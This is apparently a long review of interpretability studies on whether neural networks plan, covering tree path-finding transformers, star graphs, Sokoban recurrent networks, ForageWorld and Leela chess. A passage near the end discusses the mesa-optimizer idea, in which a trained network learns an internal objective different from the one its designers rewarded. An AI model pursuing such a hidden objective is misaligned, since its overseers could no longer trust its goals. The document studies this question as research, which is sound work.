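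The researchers then replaced the activations at the register positions with activations from a different tree. This made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it had a significant effect on longer paths. That would be expected if the network needs the extra stretches only when its own climb doesn't reach far enough. The analysis covers only edge lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, although the network trained on shuffled ones. Preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

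The main findings have held up. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, started from the published code and found that it scored single nodes instead of whole paths and that its tree generator introduced a statistical bias into the data. They fixed both problems and gave each node a single token instead of separate tokens as a parent and as a child. Their network still solved 99.9 per cent of the trees. They confirmed the account of its mechanism, but note that the exact circuit that joins the stretches remains unexplained.

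### When the goal is too far away

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, and the register positions may not hold the part of the path that the network needs. As a fallback, the heads in the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own.

The heads do this by going through every edge except those that start at the current node, lowering the score of each edge's child and raising the score of its parent. The two effects roughly cancel out for most nodes inside the tree, but leaves elsewhere only have their scores lowered. The heads skip the edges from the current node to its children, so those children aren't lowered, and any that have children of their own are raised. At A, this rule picks B over the leaf J, which happens to be correct. The rule does well on long paths because a tree with most of its 16 nodes on one path has few left for side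 branches. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left this fallback and the register positions intact in the last two layers, the network kept most of its performance at all path lengths.

Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments show that the depth a network needs depends heavily on the direction in which it writes the path. They trained a stripped-down two-layer network to write the path from root to leaf, and after 50 passes through the training data it got 54 per cent right. When it wrote the path from leaf to root instead, it reached 99.7 per cent after two passes. Each step up is a single lookup, and the network can start the next one from the node it has just written. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) adds theoretical support, proving that a one-layer transformer can learn the root-to-goal task in several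 steps, by first finding the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

### One route and no rivals

The network is clearly not recalling stored routes, because every test tree is in effect a revaluation test in which all the connections have changed, and the network solves it immediately. In the prize game, by contrast, an agent using the successor representation kept pressing the old button after a single swap.

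It also meets the formation condition. Before it writes B, it has represented several of the nodes that it will write later. The evidence for influence is good too, since disturbing the stored stretches changes the network's preferences on just those paths that depend on them. (Neither intervention inserted a particular rival route to see whether the network would follow it.)

The task barely tests the evaluation condition. Each tree has only one path from root to goal, and climbing from the goal always produces it, so the network never has to choose a route because of where it leads, as deliberation ordinarily involves. The network does seem to detect when the climb has reached the root, because the sixth layer's head stops climbing if the root is four edges above the goal. If this counts as evaluating a single plan, the network meets all three conditions.

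The register positions hold stretches of path that the network computed before it had read the goal and never uses. Someone running the alternatives test could easily mistake these for rejected options, but there is no evidence that the network discards any of them on their merits. The fallback compares rival next steps, but without using the goal. A proper test of evaluation needs a task with good and bad routes, such as the puzzle game Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues saw a network drop a route that could not work.

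### A shortcut that fails at the first step

Brinkmann and colleagues used ordinary next-token training, in which a network predicts each token from the correct text before it. The same training can fail on a task that looks easier. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length run out from a central start and the goal is at the end of one arm. The network again receives shuffled edges and writes out the path, and its only real decision is which arm to enter.

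During training, the network is given the correct path up to the node it has to predict. It can predict every node after the first by following the one edge that leads on from the previous node, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once a network has learned the cheat, only the first node provides a training signal for looking ahead. To predict that node by working back from the goal, the network has to chain several lookups, and it gets no partial credit if one of them is wrong. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, training would have to find one combination among 100,000 with no signal that it was getting close.

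The networks did no better than picking an arm at random, which succeeds half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. This was true of a small transformer, a larger one already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different design, even with 200,000 training graphs. When the researchers started a network on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. Its answers are therefore connected paths that usually lead to the wrong place, and a test that checked only whether each node connected to the one before it would miss the problem.

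Later studies found the same pattern. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the training curves show accuracy on the later nodes becoming perfect while accuracy on the first node stays at chance on new graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level results when each example uses a new graph. It reports success when every example comes from one fixed graph, which the network learns during training, and the network is tested on paths to leaves it had not practised.

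Changing the training can remove the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks did much better when trained to write the path backwards from the goal. Hiding the earlier correct steps during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, and the network then learned the nodes nearest the goal first. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a network also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved star-shaped graphs with five arms of length five, while networks trained to predict several tokens at once failed on them.

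The tree network probably avoided the trap because forks in its trees occur at every distance from the goal. In a star, every example poses the same hard decision. In a tree, a fork near the goal takes only a lookup or two to resolve, so the network can learn the easy forks first and then extend the same procedure to harder ones. Maltoni and Ferrara likewise conclude that training on the written path acts as a curriculum that takes the network from easier problems to harder ones.

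### Searches that training can and cannot find

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, deliberately provided examples of graded difficulty. Their graphs have no loops, but a node can have several parents, and there may be more than one route to the goal. The network has to name the next node on a route. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Random graphs nearly always have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly on longer searches. Another network, trained on an even mix of lookaheads in graphs designed so that rules of thumb would fail, was nearly perfect.

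This network relied on merging throughout. The position for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer joins sets that overlap. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the network adds 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can double at every layer, so five layers could extend it from one edge to 32, compared with five edges for five single-edge climbs. In practice the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. After training on lookaheads of up to 12, it could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues traced merges along the correct path in almost all the examples, but this doesn't show how the network dealt with the wrong branches.

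With eight layers and a fixed number of training examples, fewer of the 14 training runs for each graph size succeeded as the graphs grew, until hardly any did. Making the networks bigger didn't help. The networks that learned the task searched reliably within the range they had trained on.

One study found that transformers could not learn to look ahead at all, and the other found that they could look ahead 12 steps or more. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, reconcile the two by distinguishing what a network can do from what it can learn to do through training. They used stars again, asked each network only for the first node on the path, and trained it on arms of a single length so that it could not build up from easier cases. A small eight-layer transformer learned the task with arms of three nodes but not four, and extra layers made no difference. Bachmann and Nagarajan's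 finding of complete failure was therefore too strong, since their test of the first step used arms of four nodes, just past this limit. When training succeeded on stars with three or more arms, the network's attention was concentrated on the path from the goal back to the start, whereas when training failed, attention was spread evenly over the arms.

The limit of three doesn't come from the number of layers. Xu and colleagues taught the same small network to write out the backward path, then gradually removed the written steps. After this training, it solved two-armed stars with six-node arms in a single pass.

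Making the model larger helps less than one might expect. After further training on the task, two much larger language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, learned to handle arms of length five but not six. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, managed seven when the researchers gave it worked examples and switched off its hidden reasoning. Models trained on arms of five could handle up to eight, even though training on six, seven or eight left models at chance accuracy. When the trained models failed on longer arms, they often named a node that was on the correct arm but too far from the start, and for one model this accounted for 95 per cent of errors. A model would make this mistake if it worked back from the goal and ran out of steps before reaching the start.

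Writing the steps down removed the limit in this task. Models trained to write out the backward path solved stars that needed twenty steps of lookahead, after only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues had less success when their networks wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for that task, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. This may be because each step back in a star takes a single lookup, whereas a network backing out of a dead end has to search the nodes it has visited for one with an untried branch.

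## A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Unlike the tree task, it has plenty of bad routes. Bush and colleagues used eight-by-eight grids with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and stepping onto a box's square pushes the box one square in the same direction. The player cannot pull boxes, and if a wall or another box blocks a push, nothing moves.

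This means that some pushes lose the level. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. A box in a corner can't be moved out, because there are walls where the player would need to stand, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a corridor has a single entrance with a target on it, and a box stands next to that target. A second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward, but it seals the corridor, so the player can't reach the far box. The player should first push the near box out of the way, although this looks like a wasted move to anyone who considers only the entrance.

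Sokoban is also hard for computers. With boards of unlimited size, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

### The network and its thinking time

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, that plays Sokoban well. The version used in most of the later research has three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, forming 32 grids that researchers call channels. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore travels one square at a time, except through a shortcut that spreads a rough summary of the whole board. The three layers run in order three times before each move. One run through all three is called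 a tick, and the network carries its numbers over between ticks and between moves.

Bush and colleagues trained their network only with rewards, without giving it a transition model. Training lasted 250 million moves and drew on 900,000 levels. The network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. After training, it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen before.

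Guez and colleagues thought their networks behaved like planners. The networks rivalled MuZero, which has a built-in search, and could handle more boxes than they had seen in training. They also benefited from extra time. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the solve rate rises by 4.7 per cent if the network receives the opening board ten times before it has to act. Trained networks often pause for a few steps without being forced to.

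None of this was conclusive, because the network might have used the extra ticks to finish computing a complicated rule of thumb. A rule that depends on distant walls and boxes would work better once information about them had spread across the board, even if the network never planned a route.

Bush and colleagues made the extra-time test more specific with corridor levels like the one above. They built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and made the player stand still for up to five steps at the start. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A search that works back from the far end would produce this pattern, but so would a warning that spread down the corridor one square at a time without being part of any route. The researchers therefore also had to look at what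 the network was storing.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with this layout would store its plan as a map. They gave every square two labels: the direction in which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the move doesn't happen in the rest of the level. The labels depend on what the network goes on to do, so nobody can assign them until the level is over.

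They then trained probes to read the labels from the network's activations. The smallest probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it can use information about the rest of the board only if the network has encoded it in those numbers. It has 160 weights, one per number for each of the five possible answers. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square, such as a wall, a box or an empty target.

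Most squares play no further part in a level, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them, which gives "never" only a fifth of the weight. The table shows these averages, calculated from the scores they report for each answer, with ranges covering the three layers.

| Probe's input | Player's steps | Box pushes |
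|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

Widening a probe's view doubles its score when it reads the board but adds little when it reads the network. The network therefore seems to store each direction at the square it applies to. When the probes' answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap or wrong turn.

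The network could instead have stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes that read a whole layer and predict the move the network will make one to ten steps later. These probes have 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than similar probes trained on the raw board. Anyone who looked only for a list of moves might have concluded that the network had no plan.

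### Watching a plan change

The arrows develop over time. Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and read the arrows after each tick. The probes' scores rose over these ticks in all three layers. The scores measure how well the arrows match the network's later behaviour, so by themselves they show only that the network is settling on a course. But the extra time also lets it solve more levels, so the later plans are better too.

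The two abilities appeared together during training. The researchers saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. In general, the more accurately they could read a copy's arrows, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time. This fits the idea that extra time improves the arrows, although a network that is improving at everything might show some of the same correlation.

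In many levels, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, with several routes growing at once. Sometimes a route then disappears. In one level, the first arrows lead a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which cannot work because the box would block the corridor and the player couldn't get behind it for the next push. After a few more ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target, then redirect one of them.

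Bush and colleagues also changed the walls partway through a level, which amounts to a revaluation test of where actions lead. In all five examples they show of a new wall blocking the planned route, the arrows switched to another route. In five other examples, a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, and the arrows moved to it in only three. The researchers suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

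Most of the evidence that the network evaluates its routes is of this kind. The levels are hand-built, with five for each pattern, and there is no count of how often the network drops bad routes in ordinary play. The pictures also need interpreting. A route that vanishes after a few ticks may have failed a check, or a stronger route may have replaced it for reasons unrelated to where it led.

### Making the network take the long way

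To find out whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. Adding a probe's list of weights *w* for one answer to the activations *g* at a square,

*g′* = *g* + *w*,

raises the probe's score for that answer there. If the network uses the same information as the probe, its plan should change too.

The researchers tried this on 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and on another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Each set had 25 designs in eight orientations. Left alone, the network took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with random lists of about the same size.

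| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In five of the six cases, the random changes used as controls sent the network the long way about three times in ten, which is surprisingly often. For the player's route, the results varied widely from one random list to another. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short way can make the network avoid it. The difference between the arrows' success rate and the controls' is therefore a fairer measure of the arrows' influence than their success rate alone. For the player's route, the difference is 60 to 71 percentage points. For the box's route, it is 25 points in the first layer and 77 in the third.

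The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long way, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the new route. A system following a memorised route would not do this. The method worked less well without the "never" marks on the short way, especially for the player's route, so much of its effect comes from ruling out one route and leaving the network to find another.

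Bush and colleagues also built 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without extra time, because it pushed the near box into the entrance. They added an arrow for the player stepping into the corridor, as if the search from the far end had already reached that point. With this arrow, the network could solve levels that it otherwise failed. In the second layer, the player arrow worked well, but an arrow for pushing the near box aside worked no better than a random change. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the player arrow. The researchers infer that the network checks for conflicts between its plans in the second layer or on the way to the third. This is stronger evidence for evaluation than the pictures, because adding one part of a plan made the network abandon another part that conflicted with it.

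### What the probe reads and what the network uses

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network of the same design from another training run, without using probes. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand, 32 in each layer, and found that they could read many of them directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They call 59 of the channels "path channels", of which 20 represent the routes of boxes, 10 represent the player's route and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mostly mark targets, indicate the next move or have no clear meaning.

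To find out which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased channels' stored values and let the network recompute them from the current board, so those channels could still respond to the board but kept nothing from earlier moves. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the others cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

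The researchers then edited the network's activations at 10,000 moves to make it choose a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for the player | 20.7% |
| Next move, on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, since those channels come just before the output and would control the action in a network that never planned. The comparison between probes and channels is more interesting. For boxes they perform about equally, but for the player the channels succeed more than twice as often as the probe. Part of the probe's weight is on channels that merely vary along with the route, and changing those has no effect on the move. (Both scores for the player are probably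 too low, because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the other moves.)

A probe for the player scores 20.7 per cent here, whereas Bush and colleagues succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with theirs, but on a different test. They steered the network towards a second route that also solved the level and gave it many moves to respond. The test here required an immediate change to an arbitrary action.

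Bush and colleagues found the same gap in other networks. In a version with nine layers and one tick per move, their probes decoded the box routes a little more accurately at layer 8 than at layer 6, but changing the routes worked much better at layer 6. In a 24-block network without recurrence, the probes became more accurate over the early blocks, but interventions worked very well at the first block. Researchers who intervened where the probes were most accurate would have chosen the wrong layer in both networks.

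### How routes grow

Because the path channels are easy to read, the researchers could find the planning procedure in the weights that connect them. These weights form kernels, small grids that set how much each neighbouring square contributes to a square's next value.

First, kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate the squares around them. Other kernels then extend these activations. A box that moves right will next be one square to the right, so a forward kernel copies activity in the "box right" channel one square to the right. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, because a box that arrives from the left must have been there just before. The weights of these kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so they are part of a transition model, which the network learned without being given one.

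A third kind of kernel turns a route by copying activity from one direction's channel into another's. Its weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. Walls and targets add negative values that stop routes from spreading past them.

The network derives the player's route from the box's route. To push a box down, the player has to be above it, so the network copies the "box down" route into a "player down" channel, shifted up by one square. Similar extension kernels compute the player's path to the box. Finally, a set of channels picks out the arrow on the player's square, another set spreads it across the board, and the last stage of the network turns it into a move. When the board changes, the new positions of the player and boxes erase the arrows already used.

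Some of the network's path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. When two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channels store the second crossing until the first is over.

### Two equal routes

Suppose a box is at the top left of a room and a target is at the bottom right. The player can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, with the same number of pushes. In the level the researchers built, both routes appear within the first few ticks, and the "down" and "right" channels are almost equally active on the box's square.

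A winner-takes-all mechanism selects between them. On each square, every short-term direction channel strengthens itself and weakens the others. In a toy version with invented weights, a channel's new value at each tick is 1.5 times its old value minus half of its rival's old value, kept between 0 and 1.

| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
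| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The lead doubles every time, so a tiny difference becomes a clear decision. If we remove the subtraction, both channels rise to 1 and neither route disappears. Likewise, when the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in the real network, both routes stayed active.

With its weights unchanged, the network settled on "down" by the end of the second move, while it was still extending the routes elsewhere on the board. It did so because the "down" channels happen to reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels, not because of anything about the routes.

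### How a dead end disappears

The kernels that extend a route can also remove it, because they copy negative values as readily as positive ones. The researchers followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. The search back from the target reached a fork where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, because the weights for straight runs are larger, then met a wall, turned, and met another wall. There the activity became strongly negative. The negative values spread back along the route to the fork and weakened the direction the search had taken. The other direction then became active, and the search continued along it until it joined the route coming from the box.

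To check the cause, the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive. The network then failed to back up and produced a route straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on moves from 512 levels, choosing cases where a route suddenly faded just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The short-term channels also turn negative when they lose a winner-takes-all contest, which probably explains some of the difference. Unlike the pictures of vanishing routes, this experiment covers many ordinary levels and shows that the network drops a route because of an obstacle further along.

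Understanding the mechanism also allowed the researchers to repair a failure. The network had trained on boards of 10 squares by 10, including the outer walls. On a 40 × 40 version of the fork level, its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and never joined up. Increasing the weights that maintain and extend the routes made them last longer, and the network solved the level. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the scaling factor as 1.4. Its appendix, however, attributes the success to a factor of 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the route gets stuck in a loop and the other activations become chaotic, so 1.2 seems to be the correct figure. (The network's last stage accepts only boards of the original size, so on larger ones the researchers used a small probe to convert the activations into moves.)

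Four more networks, trained separately, also developed path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern, so the procedure doesn't appear to be an accident of one training run.

### The claim of a learned optimiser

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system with an internal search and an internal objective, which is the definition Demski was responding to. They worried that a network might learn a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims that the Sokoban network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function.

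The case that the network searches is strong, because it generates routes, extends them, drops some and acts on those that remain. It is more doubtful that the search has an objective. The researchers propose that the activations in the path channels work somewhat like values. Positive activity starts at targets and negative activity at obstacles, both spread along the routes, and the network follows the more active route.

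The values in the path channels do not represent a route's length, although training subtracted a tenth of a point from the reward for every step, so shorter routes earned more. The network still usually chooses the shorter route because routes take time to extend and the shorter one connects first. The researchers demonstrated this by giving the network two partly drawn routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route, which arrived with stronger activity because it finished in a straight line. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, the network chose the short one.

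One could say that a network that never scores length is only running a race between its routes, not evaluating them. The outcome can depend on a head start, a straight finish or, as with the two equal routes, a quirk of the weights. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change which plan wins, and the researchers can't explain why. The network doesn't seem to contain a standard for judging routes that someone could change without also changing the search. It does produce an estimate of future reward, which the researchers think it probably gets by counting active squares in the path channels, but in their account the estimate doesn't help choose a route.

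But a race can be a good way to evaluate length. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, extends every route by one step at a time and returns the first one to reach the goal, so it always finds a shortest route without comparing lengths. The Sokoban network does something similar, though less reliably, when its routes start together. In the experiment with the longer route, the researchers had to supply the head start.

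The network also evaluates whether a route is possible, separately from its length. It drops a route when an obstacle lies further along, and the intervention at the wall shows that the obstacle is the cause. This meets the evaluation condition in the three-part definition of planning, because the network evaluates a route by a predicted consequence. Because formation and influence are already well supported, it seems fair to say that the network plans. It also passes the alternatives test more convincingly than the tree network did, since two complete routes can coexist before one suppresses the other.

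Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how explicitly a system has to represent its objective. NicholasKees and janus suggested looking for a part of a network that represents the target separately from the search, and here eight channels mainly mark the targets. If the targets are somewhere else, the same kernels build routes to them. But preferences for connecting boxes to targets and for short routes are built into those kernels. A revaluation test, which changes what outcomes are worth, for example by making one target more valuable than the others, might help settle the question. This network can't be tested that way, because the board shows where the targets are but can't show their worth.

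Twenty-one of the network's channels remain unlabeled, and the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Sokoban suits this design unusually well, because the game is a grid with local rules and the network is a stack of grids with local connections. Bush and colleagues found similar but preliminary signs of planning in the network without recurrence and in a DRC that played a small version of Pac-Man, which is also a grid game.

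### Foraging in a more open world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a less tidy environment called ForageWorld. The agent lives in a randomly generated arena of 96 by 96 squares but sees only the 9-by-11 window around it. It has to find food that runs out, return to lakes to drink, avoid predators and sleep. Its reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. The agent is controlled by a recurrent network that, again, is not given a transition model.

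Trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops from their starting point, then began to return directly to places where they had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that, 50 steps before eating, agents favoured patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse.

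This shows that the agents remember places and take several needs into account, but they could do that without comparing possible journeys. A network could keep a cache of values, one for each patch, reduce a patch's value after a meal or an attack there, and head for the patch with the highest total.

The researchers also trained decoders to read the agent's past and future positions from the network's activity, to estimate how far back it remembers and how far ahead it plans. Decoding a future position is a readout result and has the same weakness as the recordings of rats on their way to a choice. An agent walking towards a lake will probably be near the lake in 20 steps, and a decoder can predict this from its present position and heading. In some experiments, Simmons-Edler and colleagues had also trained the network to report its own position, so finding position in its activity is less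 surprising than finding arrows in a Sokoban network trained only on rewards. This extra training improved performance in large arenas but not in small ones, so the agents seem to use a sense of where they are when they have a long way to travel.

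## A chess network that moves without a search program

A chess player has to plan around an opponent, because a good move must still work after the opponent's best reply. Most chess programs therefore search explicitly through moves, replies and further moves. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program that combines such a search with a neural network. The network can also choose moves without the search, and it still plays far better than most amateurs. It chooses each move from the current board in one pass through its layers, so any looking ahead has to happen within that pass.

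The network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The full program uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if the positions after it have good values. When the search reaches its limit on visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

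These visit counts also help train the network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes training Leela's newer networks on games that an older network played against itself, with a search of 600 positions before each move. Suppose 480 of the 600 visits went to a knight move, 90 to a rook move and 30 to all the others. Training then pushes the policy for that board towards 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The network learns to predict from the board alone which moves a search would favour.

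Like the 2,401-row table for the prize game, Leela's network might therefore reproduce a search's answers without searching when it plays. It couldn't have stored every board, because there are far too many, but it could have learned many rules of thumb about the moves that searches favour. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could recognise that pattern without representing what happens next. Alternatively, training could have produced a mechanism that works out future moves.

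### Why strength doesn't settle it

In early 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* how well a network could play chess without a search program. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates. To play, a program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

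The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. People may resign lost positions that a program would play on, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ruoss and colleagues also compared several players in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles:

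| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's value, applied after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

By the standard rating formula, Leela's policy alone would score about 4 points in 100 games against Leela with search. The policy alone is still a strong player, and newer networks are stronger. Monroe and Chalmers's largest model slightly outperformed the 270-million-weight network while using about a thirtieth of the computation per move.

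Memorised boards can't explain these results, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in Ruoss and colleagues' training data. However, a network that passes this new-case test may be using general rules of thumb instead of looking ahead. The network trained on Stockfish's estimates could be a model-free chooser that computes its scores instead of reading them from a table.

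The number of layers is also weak evidence about whether the network plans. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of weights, those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of a set of puzzles respectively, while those with 2 or 4 layers did much worse. Depth would help a network that looked one step further ahead in each layer, but it would also help one that built complicated patterns out of simple ones.

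When several moves all seem certain to win, the network may start towards one checkmate and then switch to another, because it scores every position afresh. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions. The switching shows that the network doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next, unlike the Sokoban network, which keeps its routes between moves. But it might still look ahead within a single pass, and finding out required examining its activations.

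### Puzzles that defeat a weak network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of Leela's networks, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own list of activations in every layer. The score for a move depends on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored at the squares those moves involve.

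The researchers needed positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only puzzles in which Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because otherwise they wouldn't know which future moves to look for. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

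In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (squares are named by column letter and row number). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. On the third move, counting each side's turn as one, White moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. A player who counted pieces after the second move would think White had thrown away a knight. The knight's move is good only because the rook can then give checkmate on h4.

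If the network looks ahead, h4 should therefore affect its choice of the knight's move, even though no piece moves there immediately. Information from h4 also has to reach g6, where the network scores the knight's move.

### Following one line

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test how much each square mattered. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that made Leela's network rate the winning move poorly but hardly affected the weak network's output. They then patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time.

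In the knight puzzle, the changed square was h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 dominated in the late ones. The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. We would expect this sequence if the network registers the change, computes its effect on the third move, and passes the result to the square used to score the first move.

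They measured the effects in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Two thirds of the way through the network, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they excluded the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

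Jenner and colleagues next tested the links between squares by patching the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Head L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, L12H12's largest entry was the one for information passing from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the link from h4 to g6.

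Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. The effect was much larger than that of removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. Removing one entry can change the network's choice, even though the network has about 1.5 million attention entries. In most puzzles, though, the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

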